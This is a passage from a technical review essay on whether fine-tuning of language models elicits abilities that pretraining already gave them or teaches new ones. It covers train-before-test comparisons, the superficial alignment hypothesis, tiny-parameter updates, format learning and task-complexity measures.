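Giving all the models the same fine-tuning removed the gap between newer and older ones, but scores still rose with pretraining compute. The trend also became more regular, with the fitted line accounting for 94% of the variation in MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 99% after it. Since models given the same fine-tuning still scored differently, as the OLMo-1B checkpoints did, the fine-tuning data cannot have supplied all the answers.

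Pythia's developers pretrained the models on text that probably contained few test-like questions. Before fine-tuning, every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU, so the larger ones appeared to know no more than the smaller ones. After fine-tuning, their scores rose with pretraining compute along nearly the same line as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Pretraining had therefore improved the larger models in a way that MMLU's lettered questions did not show before fine-tuning.

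Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how the point at which scores leave chance moved as they fine-tuned the older models on more examples. The table gives it in arithmetic operations of pretraining:

| Fine-tuning examples | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | – |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 9.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 × 10²¹ |
| 320,000 | – | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

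The two smallest Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million weights, took roughly 1.3 × 10²⁰ and 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations to pretrain. Both amounts are below the lowest MMLU threshold, so the fitted line predicts that even 64,000 examples would leave these models at chance. They gain little because they know little. The newer models also have small gains, but the reason is that they can already answer by letter.

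The GSM8K column is harder to explain by format alone. The threshold fell by more than two thirds between 64,000 and 320,000 examples, but a model should need far fewer examples to learn GSM8K's format, which is to work through a problem and state a number. The full training went through 600,000 examples three times, for about 1.8 million presentations, more than fifty times as many as Bunn and colleagues used.

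The equal GSM8K scores have two possible explanations. The older models may have already had the mathematical skill and needed only to learn how to use it in the test, or the 600,000 solved problems may have taught them skills that the newer models had learned during pretraining. "Training on the test task" covers both, because the task is solving word problems. The distinction matters little for ranking models fairly, which was the aim of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, but it determines whether the gain is elicitation. Sequence scoring gives an independent check for MMLU, but the study offers no similar check for mathematics because GSM8K has no listed options.

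As in the checkpoint experiments, stronger models may also have learned more from the same fine-tuning examples. This is a serious possibility because they had 600,000 mathematics problems to learn from.

### Model rankings

*Train-before-test* means giving every model the same task training before comparing their scores. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt studied its effect on rankings in a follow-up paper, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). As Wang and Heckel summarize it, models often rank substantially differently on tests of related abilities, and fine-tuning each model on a test's own training set makes the rankings agree more closely.

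Wang and Heckel found the same pattern using a different kind of training. They compared GSM8K with MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems with lettered options. The rank correlation between the two tests rose from 0.58 before training to 0.91 after it, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The tests require similar mathematics but different answer formats, so much of the earlier disagreement probably came from differences in how well models handled the formats. A variant of GSM8K with a similar format agreed closely with GSM8K both before and after training.

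If stronger models learn more from any training set, training could also make rankings agree better by teaching the models something new. Better agreement therefore does not prove that the training taught nothing, which is one reason to look at methods that give the model very little to learn from.

### Training with almost no answers

Wang and Heckel designed their method, test-time reinforcement-learning alignment, to avoid the need for a training set. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the answers that earn a reward more probable. The method has two stages:

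1. The model practises repeatedly on a single question with a known answer and earns a reward for getting it right. This mainly shows the model what kind of reply the test requires.
2. The model practises on the test's own questions without seeing their answers. It writes 32 replies to each question, and the most common final answer counts as correct.

A model trained on the test questions could overfit to them even without seeing the answers. To check, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

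With only one known answer, the method can hardly teach much mathematics directly, but it does more than teach a format. Suppose a model reaches the right number in 13 of its 32 replies, an average score of 41%, and reaches no wrong number more than 5 times. The vote picks the right number, so training towards the vote can raise the score to nearly 100%. The model becomes more consistent without learning any outside facts, and possibly without any change in format. On MATH500, the second stage alone raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, by more than the first stage alone. Greater consistency may therefore explain a good part of the gain.

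The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model whose pretraining focused on mathematics, and versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. In published results, the fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After Wang and Heckel applied their method to all of these models, the gap nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. They infer that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task.

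The gap may have shrunk partly because of how Wang and Heckel measured it. They took the 27-point gap from earlier papers, which could differ in prompts and settings, and measured the later scores themselves. For example, a Llama model with 3 billion weights had a published MATH500 score of 0.6%, and a fine-tuned version had a published score of 50.0%. After the two-stage method, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. Most of the change in the gap came from the base model's rise, but the fine-tuned version's score fell by almost 4 points, which may reflect different test conditions. The base model's 0.6% almost certainly reflects a problem with the answer format, because so little training raised it so far.

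The base model needed few known answers to catch up with the versions trained by reinforcement learning, though it is also unsurprising that it caught up after reinforcement learning of its own. The small number of answers supports the view that the fine-tuned versions had learned little that the base model could not reach by itself. However, Qwen2.5-Math may be unusually favourable to this conclusion, since its scores can rise even when the training rewards are random.

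The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which were trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, kept their lead after the two-stage method. Wang and Heckel take this as evidence that learning from a strong teacher can improve reasoning itself. The true lead may be larger, because their tests cut replies off at 3,072 tokens, which could lower the scores of models that write long solutions. The method closed the gap for other versions but not for these, so it does seem able to separate some real improvements from familiarity with a test.

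### A clinical test

Developers may prepare models for standard mathematics tests because these are so popular, so Wang and Heckel also used MIMIC-CDM, a test based on hospital cases. In the version they used, a model receives the patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports together, and must choose among four conditions and write its choice in a box. The scoring program accepts only an exact match. For this test, they used four labelled cases in the first stage, one for each condition.

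All the models were trained on the same four labelled cases. They could not have learned much medicine from these, yet their final scores were far apart. Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, rose from 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 42.3%. MedGemma-3-4B, a larger model adapted to medicine, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, scored about as well as the doctors in an earlier study of the same test.

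But the test may be a poor measure of the medical knowledge stored in the models, because the prompt includes diagnostic criteria for the conditions. A model can do well by reading the case carefully and applying the criteria. The training may have brought out the ability to do that and to answer in the required form. Wang and Heckel did not try the harder version of the test, in which a model must decide which examinations and laboratory tests to request.

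The clinical test also shows why the labelled cases are necessary. When the researchers skipped the first stage for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time and scored exactly 25%. The vote rewards agreement even when the answer is wrong, so a model that starts with too little skill can settle on one answer for every case. The method therefore works less reliably on weak base models, and a low score after training does not always mean the model lacked the knowledge.

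### The choice of training data

Whether giving base models the same training makes for a fair comparison depends on the training data. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems, and its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Their own method uses one labelled question, and the score varied by less than 1 point across three choices of that question.

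The 16-point swing is almost as large as the 19-point lead that equal training removed on GSM8K. All four runs used the same base model, so differences in prior knowledge can't explain the swing. Some of the solutions may have suited the model's existing way of reasoning better, and others may have disrupted it. A low score after fine-tuning may therefore come from a weak base model or from training data that suits it badly, and it is impossible to determine which from the results of one training set.

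### A small and a larger model on the same decisions

In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) compared the effect of fine-tuning on two models already trained to follow instructions: Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion weights, and Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion. They wanted the models to choose quickly among listed options, like Jev, a commercial system that returns a probability for each option without writing text. Their prompt numbers the options and ends with "Best answer: [". The program then compares the probabilities the model assigns to "1]", "2]" and so on. This is label scoring with numbers, which allows far more options than letters would.

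The fine-tuning used 12,000 examples from 12 datasets, mostly on reasoning and on *intent classification*, the task of deciding what a customer or user wants. The scores, in per cent, changed as follows:

| Test | 0.6B, before | 0.6B, after | 4B, before | 4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 22.2 | 60.5 | 69.0 | 75.2 |
| MMLU | 46.8 | 47.8 | 77.1 | 77.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 54.2 | 60.3 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
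| TriviaQA | 4.0 | 4.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 |

The Banking77 task is to identify which of 77 intents a bank customer's message expresses. The small model gained 38 points and the larger one gained 6, though the small model still finished 15 points behind. A weaker model can therefore gain much more than a stronger one if it starts out worse at the task.

Scores on MMLU and TriviaQA barely changed. TriviaQA tests general knowledge and has the model write its own answer, so practice at choosing numbered options should not help unless the training also adds facts. Both models could already handle short lists of options like those in MMLU. The results suggest that the 12,000 examples added almost no general knowledge, and Li and Wagle conclude that such fine-tuning cannot supply knowledge that pretraining left out.

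They attribute the small model's gain on Banking77 to learning "basic format compliance", but their results count against the simplest version of that explanation, in which the model learned to give valid answers. The scoring program compared only valid option numbers, so the model could not lose points for an invalid reply. When the model wrote out its answers instead, it scored 21.9%, almost the same, which shows that it was already giving valid answers but most of them were wrong.

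The gain could instead come from learning to match a meaning to its number in a very long list, a form of symbol binding, or from learning to classify intents. The training data covered both, since a quarter of the examples came from three intent-classification datasets, one with 60 options and another with 151. No customer messages from Banking77 appeared in these datasets, but some of its intent names did.

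A separate training set with about 48,000 intent examples, 16 times as many as the main set's 3,000, raised the small model to 64.0%, only 3.5 points higher than the main set did. Most of the gain thus comes with a few thousand examples, as one would expect if the model were learning the format, but it might also learn the general idea of intent classification that quickly. The comparison is also imperfect because the two sets differed in their other data. Every mixture that Li and Wagle tried included intent classification, so these results can't show how much of the 38 points was in-domain learning. Training on equally long numbered lists about an unrelated subject would help to settle this.

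Practice with a format can also do harm, as it did with the larger training set. About half of that set was intent questions, and it had no yes-or-no questions. After training on it, the 4B model answered "yes" to 49 of 74 yes-or-no questions, up from 36, although "yes" was right for only 35. Its score on a broader set of decisions fell from 81.4% to 74.9%. Training on a wider mixture of question types avoided that drop in one version and made it smaller in others.

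### Two generations of Qwen

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether the same few examples help more when pretraining has covered the subject better. They argue that a model with enough mathematical knowledge needs only a few good demonstrations to solve difficult problems. Their training set has 817 problems, selected from tens of millions, with detailed solutions that include checks of their steps.

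Qwen1.5-32B-Chat and the later Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct have the same architecture and 32 billion weights each, but the newer model's pretraining included better data, especially in mathematics and code. After the same fine-tuning, the older model scored 10.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, and the newer one scored 57.1%. On MATH500, they scored 60.4% and 94.8%.

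These figures show a large difference between the models after training, but not how much each one gained. The newer model scored 16.5% on AIME and 79.4% on MATH500 before training, so it gained about 41 and 15 points. Ye and colleagues do not give the older model's scores before training in this comparison, so it may have gained very little, or a good deal from a much lower start.

The comparison also doesn't isolate pretraining data quality, because it does not control for the amount of pretraining and the two models had already had different instruction training. The training examples may also have suited the newer model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, better because it wrote some of the candidate solutions. Still, the 47-point gap on AIME is hard to explain by these differences alone, and it fits the view that a few hundred examples can only build on what a model already has.

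But the examples taught more than an answer format. The trained model wrote longer solutions, and it rechecked its calculations and corrected mistakes much more often than the untrained model. The quality of the examples also mattered. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 100,000 problems from another collection, its AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%.

The gap between the two Qwen models doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that older models catch up after equal training, because the experiments differed. The 56-model comparison held pretraining compute constant, used a main mathematics test much easier than AIME, and trained on more than 700 times as many mathematics examples (600,000 rather than 817). One possible reason the older models caught up in that comparison is that the larger training set taught them mathematics they lacked. That explanation is easier to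 rule out when the training set is smaller or when fine-tuning uses adapters with little room for new facts.

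## How little training is enough, and what it changes

If training on only a hundred examples, or training only a hundred parameters, brings a model most of the way to the score it would reach with full fine-tuning, the model probably had the ability already. These two limits are separate, since a training run can change every parameter using very few examples, or change only a few parameters using thousands of examples.

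### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made the argument from few examples well known. It proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which covers a model's capabilities as well as its knowledge. Under this hypothesis, later training teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

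To test this, they fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. They chose prompts on varied subjects and answers in a consistent style. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of the leading assistants of early 2023. The workers rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and DaVinci003's, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer the model's answers to those of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

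The result shows that a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples can give answers people like. It is weaker evidence about what the model knows and can do, because a rater may prefer a well-organized answer that is wrong.

### What more examples add

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed how serious that weakness is. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of new GSM8K problems, and the GSM8K-trained model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the same answers, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K-trained model's 0.24%.

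They also trained base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps of reasoning. Scores roughly followed a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where P is the score, D the number of examples and b a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. If the training taught only a format, the scores should have levelled off early.

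Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the models' mistakes on GSM8K and on the multi-step questions. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 training examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set. The later gains must therefore come from something other than format, which is the best evidence against the hypothesis as Zhou and colleagues worded it.

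It is less clear whether the model learns something new. Training on thousands of worked solutions could teach a model to reason, or it could make the model more reliable at using a way of reasoning it picked up in pretraining. The researchers allow for both. The stronger base models also stayed ahead at every amount of training, and the larger ones improved faster as the number of examples grew, which fits either explanation.

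One of their results even points towards elicitation. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining cutoff. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, and a copy fine-tuned on multi-step reasoning answered 32%, although its fine-tuning data contained nothing about the events. The extra 24 points may come from better guessing, or from information about the events that was in the pretraining text despite the cutoff.

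Nathan Lambert, who works on training open models, accepts much of the critics' evidence but still thinks post-training is mostly elicitation, meaning that it extracts and amplifies behaviour already in the base model. He thinks a bigger base model has more to extract. In his Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong because it reduces the change to style. Reinforcement learning can get a base model to write long chains of reasoning, which raise its scores on hard tests. He compares post-training to the aerodynamic changes that make a Formula 1 car much faster after the team starts the season with a new chassis and engine.

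Lambert's example is OLMoE, a model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 with most of its pretraining unchanged. However, he counts the last, high-quality stage of pretraining as part of "post-training", and that stage can add a lot of knowledge. A better argument is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can beat supervised training on millions, as we would expect if the model mostly had to select among methods it could already use. Lambert admits that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

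The critics have weakened the claim that later training changes only style and format, which looks false for mathematics. The claim that it mostly draws on what the model learned in pretraining still stands. Training on LIMO's 817 solutions made a model recheck its work more often, which fits this second claim better than the first.

### Counting trained parameters

A *parameter* is any number that training adjusts. Instead of limiting the examples, researchers can limit how many parameters may change and see how much of the gain remains. If S₀ is the base model's score, S_full its score after full fine-tuning and Sₙ its score after training only n parameters, the share of the gap recovered is

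R(n) = (Sₙ − S₀) / (S_full − S₀).

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the gap. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions. As more parameters are trained, the share of the gap recovered follows a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then flattening. The pattern held across model sizes and families, several kinds of task, and models trained to reason at length.

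These percentages don't show how much full fine-tuning improved the model. A weak base model might rise from 25% to 32% with full fine-tuning, and training a hundred parameters might recover half of that gain, or 3.5 points. High recovery means that a small change does nearly as well as full fine-tuning, which can happen even when the model knew little.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went lower still, using reinforcement learning on mathematics. Ordinary LoRA cannot shrink below a few million parameters in a model of this size, because its matrices must match the width of the network. Their method, TinyLoRA, works as follows:

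1. Take the strongest directions in which each weight matrix W already transforms its input, using a standard decomposition of W into UΣVᵀ.
2. Fix a few small random matrices P₁ to Pᵤ, which never change.
3. Train only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ that say how much of each random matrix to add, so that W becomes W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.
4. Share the same v across many layers, or across all of them.

The number of trained parameters can be as low as one. Training 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

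The rise to 91% looks less impressive beside another of their results. In a comparison covering several mathematics tests, the same untrained model has a GSM8K score of 88.2%, a figure that Morris and colleagues took from earlier work. Different test conditions can therefore account for about 12 of the 15 points without any training at all. On the harder tests, the small updates did more. The averages over six tests, GSM8K included, were:

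| Model | Trained parameters | Before | After | After full training | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16 | 32.7 | 37.1 | 48.0 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 252 | 32.7 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 40.3 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 196 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 59.5 | 29% |
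| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 392 | 37.2 | 52.8 | 59.5 | 70% |

The scores before training and after full training again come from earlier work, so the shares of the gap recovered are approximate. Still, training about the same number of parameters recovered more than twice as much of the gap in the 7B instruction-tuned model as in the 3B one. Morris and colleagues found that larger models across the Qwen2.5 family needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of full training.

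Of the two main model families, Qwen needed about a tenth as many trained parameters overall as Llama to reach the same score. With 100 trained parameters, the 3B Qwen model averaged 74% on GSM8K and the 3B Llama model 60%. With fewer than five, Llama models barely improved. Morris and colleagues suggest that the architecture or the pretraining may explain the difference, and they cite evidence that Qwen's pretraining text included problems similar to those in the tests. If so, a tiny update may partly elicit remembered solutions, which are less useful than skill at mathematics.

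*Neural Thickets*, a 2026 paper, offers a geometric reason why stronger models need less training. Many small random changes to the weights of a large, well-pretrained model produce a version that is good at some particular task, so a developer can try random changes and keep the best version. Near the weights of a small or undertrained model, such versions are so rare that finding one takes systematic training. Choosing one of 1,000 random versions adds only about 10 bits of information, so nearly everything that makes the chosen version good must come from the pretrained weights.

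### What a small update can rule out

Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each hold 208 bits, or 26 bytes. The sentence "The capital of France is Paris" takes 30 bytes as plain text. An answer to a four-option question carries up to two bits, so an update of this size could store at most 104 such answers. If an update this small raised a model's score across thousands of factual questions, the model could not have got the facts from fine-tuning. A gain on factual questions from a small enough update is therefore close to proof that fine-tuning elicited knowledge the model already had.

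Skills are different, because a short rule can apply to any number of questions. A model might be able to sort a list and to add two numbers, but never have done one after the other. A few bits might be enough to make it sort a list and add the two largest entries, even if no prompt had got it to do so before. Calling this elicitation would be only partly right, because the model already had both skills but not the combination. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use toy models to show that even a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data.

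An update with little room for knowledge can still come from a lot of training. In the GSM8K experiment, the model went through 7,500 problems three times and made four attempts at each problem on each pass, so training used about 90,000 right-or-wrong marks to set the update's 13 numbers.

The need for a large update doesn't show that the model lacked the ability. When Morris and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, training 13 parameters brought the 7B model only to 83% on GSM8K, training 120 brought it to 84%, and doing well took at least a million. They argue that the right-or-wrong mark used in reinforcement learning carries at most one bit, nearly all of it relevant, whereas supervised fine-tuning pushes the model to reproduce every word of a written solution, including details irrelevant to solving the problem. The base model's latent ability was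 the same in both cases, so the size of the update needed depends heavily on how the training presents the task.

### Format comes first

The number of trained parameters limits how much training could have added. Researchers have examined the training steps and the network itself to find out what training changes.

In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model with 13 billion weights, on RTE, a set of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must say "True" if the first sentence implies the second and "False" if it does not. To separate format from content, they also made a copy of the data with the labels shuffled at random. A model can learn from this copy that every answer is "True" or "False", but not when each is right.

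Each training step moves the model's weights along a gradient, the direction that raises the probability of the desired answers fastest. Wang and colleagues computed the gradients for the real labels and for the shuffled ones, then measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The cosine was close to 1 at the start, so correct and random labels pushed the model in almost the same direction. After 400 steps it had fallen to about 0.2. Because there are only two labels, about half the shuffled ones are still correct by chance, which gives the gradients some overlap throughout training. This overlap alone cannot explain the near-perfect agreement at the start, because it was still present when the cosine had fallen to 0.2.

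The model learned the format so thoroughly that it used it even on tasks that called for other answers. After 300 steps, it replied "True" or "False" to 90% of general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, even though the prompt included a solved example with a proper answer. After 500 steps, it did the same for more than 99% of requests to translate English into German.

Their remedy, called ProMoT, trains in two stages. The first freezes the model and trains only a short sequence of vectors placed before the input, which absorb most of the format. The second freezes those vectors and trains the model. After the vectors were removed, the model kept much more of its ability at other tasks. A model trained this way on RTE also became better at summarizing than the original, so the second stage had apparently improved something more general than the choice between two words. Long enough format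 training therefore probably teaches the model something, although the first few hundred steps may teach it very little.

### Changing the output and nothing else

If a base model already contains most of what it needs to act as an assistant, it should be possible to get assistant-like answers without training it at all. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) tests this with three hand-written rules that adjust the probabilities Llama-2-7B gives to the next token:

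- make the end of the answer steadily more probable as the answer grows longer;
- raise or lower the probability of 15 particular tokens, for example making "I" and "We" rarer because the base model often began a mistaken refusal with them;
- penalize any token that the answer has already used.

A judge compared the plain base model and the model with the rules against the same base model fine-tuned on the LIMA examples. The plain base model won 2.4% of the time and the model with the rules won 24.4%, where 50% would mean that the judge preferred the two equally. Dropping any one rule cut the second figure to between 10% and 16%. The rules contain no facts and don't depend on what the user asked, so any relevance in the answers must have come from the base model. The answers were often poor, though. Of three published examples, the researchers considered only one, an explanation of kickball,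 really good.

The same study fine-tuned the model on the LIMA answers with the prompts removed, so it never saw which answer belonged to which request. It still won 43.3% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the model gave the right answer to a request a higher probability than a random good answer to another request in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. This is an easy test, since the right answer usually shares its subject with the request, but it shows that the model could link requests to their answers before fine-tuning.

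Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, used the same idea to measure how much of a chat model's advantage is superficial. They kept the Llama-2 base model fixed except for its last layer, which turns the network's final internal state into token probabilities, and trained that layer to imitate the output of Llama-2-chat. Training only this layer can favour some words over others, but it cannot alter how the rest of the network processes a given text.

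This recovered an average of 58% of the chat models' gain in mathematics and 78% of their gain on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It also removed all the harmful replies on a safety test. One example shows how a change of wording can improve a calculation. Asked for the total cost of several dozen pastries, the base model added the prices per dozen and got $203. With the new last layer, it began "To find the total cost", multiplied each price by the number of dozens, and correctly got $204, $160 and $330. It then added these to get $894 instead of $694, an error the chat model did not make.

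The opening words started the model on an approach that let it use multiplication it already knew. Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so style and skill are hard to separate whenever it writes out its working. "Superficial" here also refers to the change's location rather than its size, since this layer has about 131 million weights in the 7B model.

A further experiment bears on a question that the checkpoint and model-family comparisons left open, which is whether strong models gain more because they know more or because they learn faster. Chen and colleagues built a version of the correction that works on output probabilities, derived it from the 7B models, and attached it to the 13B base model without training the larger model at all. In per cent, the scores changed as follows:

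| Test | 7B base | 7B with correction | 13B base | 13B with the 7B correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.7 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 16.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 34 | 46 | 23 | 55 |

The larger model gained more on both tests, and faster learning cannot explain this because the model learned nothing. This directly supports the view that the same change of format brings out more in a stronger base model. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the difference on GSM8K is under three points.

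### What happens to the skills underneath

Nobody knows exactly which skills a real language model has before fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, avoided this problem by using small artificial models. They made some by translating a short program directly into network weights, and trained others on strings generated by a made-up grammar.

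In the main experiment, a model learned in pretraining to count how often certain letters appear in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. They designed some of the fine-tuning data so that each string had exactly one more b than a, which meant the model could either learn to count b or keep counting a and add one.

What the model learned to count depended on how often b had been the target in pretraining. When b had been the target in only 0.1% of the counting tasks, the fine-tuned model usually did well only on rigged strings, which suggests that it was counting a. Jain and colleagues call the added step a *wrapper*, a small transformation on top of an old skill. When they removed between 5 and 15 neurons from such a model, it went back to counting a and got worse at the new task. When b had been the target in 10% or 30% of the counting tasks, the model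 learned to count b properly, as long as some of the training strings broke the pattern.

That last result complicates the view that fine-tuning brings out what a model already knows. The models were not good at counting b before fine-tuning, and Jain and colleagues conclude that they learned to do it during fine-tuning. Earlier exposure had made the skill easier to learn but had not fully taught it. This could partly explain why later checkpoints and larger models do better after the same format training.

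They also tested more realistic models that write short children's stories. They trained models to stop using plot twists, then to use them again, and compared them with a model whose pretraining data had contained none. Two of the retrained models and the comparison model all started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 training steps, the two retrained models had reached 56% and 44%, and the comparison model 31%. After 3,000 steps, the retrained models were at 75% and 81%, and the comparison model was at 81%. A model that already has a skill recovers it sooner, but after enough training you can't tell from the scores which model had it to begin with.

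Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed measurements for stored facts in full-sized models in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*. They had each base model complete sentences about facts from Wikipedia, using 21 wordings and 10 attempts at each, and sorted the facts by how often the completion was right. They then fine-tuned five Llama models on questions about these facts and tested them on others.

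Performance peaked at 240 training examples, and scores were up to 14 points lower with 1,920. The effect of adding examples depended heavily on how often the base model had already completed the training facts correctly. In one set of runs with Llama-3-8B, going from 240 to 1,920 examples lowered the score by 10 points when the base model had never completed the facts correctly, and by half a point when it had done so between a quarter and half of the time. The score rose by about one point when the base model had nearly always completed them correctly.

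We would expect an early peak if the model first learns how to answer and further training only disturbs what it knows. The scores by type of fact support this, because fine-tuning helped the model state facts it could already produce but almost none that it could not. After training on 1,920 examples, Llama-3-8B correctly answered between 83% and 93% of the test questions whose facts the base model had nearly always completed correctly, but fewer than 2% of those whose facts the base model had never completed correctly.

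The researchers also compared the base and fine-tuned models' probabilities for the first word of the answer, using facts the base model knew well. The difference shrank as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples, then increased with larger sets, most of all after training on unfamiliar facts. As the difference increased, the fine-tuned model got more of the well-known facts wrong.

Finally, they reset some of the fine-tuned weights to their original values. More than 70% of the total change to Llama-3-8B was in 1% of its weights. Resetting the 20% of weights that had changed most removed over 90% of the total change and raised the score of the model trained on 1,920 unfamiliar facts from 45% to 55%. Much of the change was therefore unnecessary or harmful. But when they reset 60% of the weights, leaving about 1% of the change, every model scored below 4%. The original weights hold the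 facts, so the models most likely lost the ability to state them in the required form, although a partly reset network may simply work badly.

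## Formal accounts of eliciting and teaching

A thousand examples, thirteen parameters and three hand-written rules are all small additions to a model, but they are in different units, so it is hard to compare them or to decide how small an addition must be to count as elicitation. Three recent accounts offer more exact measures. Task complexity is the least information a developer must add to a model to reach a given score. Excess description length is the information a model gains about a task during training. Response coverage is the probability that a model gives good answers before that training.

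### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure a task by the length of the shortest computer program that does it well enough. A task T has a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. In grade-school mathematics, for example, the input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and the answer "five" scores 1. The complexity of T at a target score δ is

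C(T, δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T.

A program that solves 90% of such problems would presumably be very long, because it has to understand English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. Now let the program use a language model with weights θ, without counting the weights towards its length:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T with access to θ.

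The difference C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ) is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model and simple with one.

Suppose a task has 10,000 four-option questions whose answers follow no pattern. Without a model, a program that answers them all correctly must store two bits per answer, or 20,000 bits. With a model that knows every answer but not the format, a prompt of a few hundred bits may be enough. With a weaker base model that knows a tenth of the answers and is visibly unsure of the rest, the program must still store the other 9,000 answers, which takes 18,000 bits, and adding those bits would be teaching.

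### Measured program lengths

No algorithm can compute task complexity in general. But any program that reaches the target score sets an upper bound, since the shortest one cannot be longer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote Python programs of three kinds:

- a program that puts a few solved examples in the prompt;
- a program that contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering;
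- a program that contains the weights of a trained adapter, or of the whole fine-tuned model.

They counted the script and its stored data, but not standard software libraries or the work of finding the program. An adapter trained on 395,000 problems therefore counts as short if the adapter itself is small. The method also favours strong models because the programs use the model to compress their stored examples. The same examples take fewer bits, and so make a shorter program, when the model assigns them a higher probability.

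The researchers tested SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion. On their own, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. In translation from English to French, 499 bytes raised the 7-billion-weight model from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows rules such as "use only lowercase", all three models reached their best scores with programs slightly over 1.25 megabytes.

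The 545-byte program is good evidence of elicitation. In a program that uses solved examples, the script alone takes 3,704 bits, so if this program used them, they took only about 650 bits, which is very little room for teaching arithmetic. But the starting scores come from an empty prompt and probably understate what the models could do, as the untrained letter scores did for OLMo-1B.

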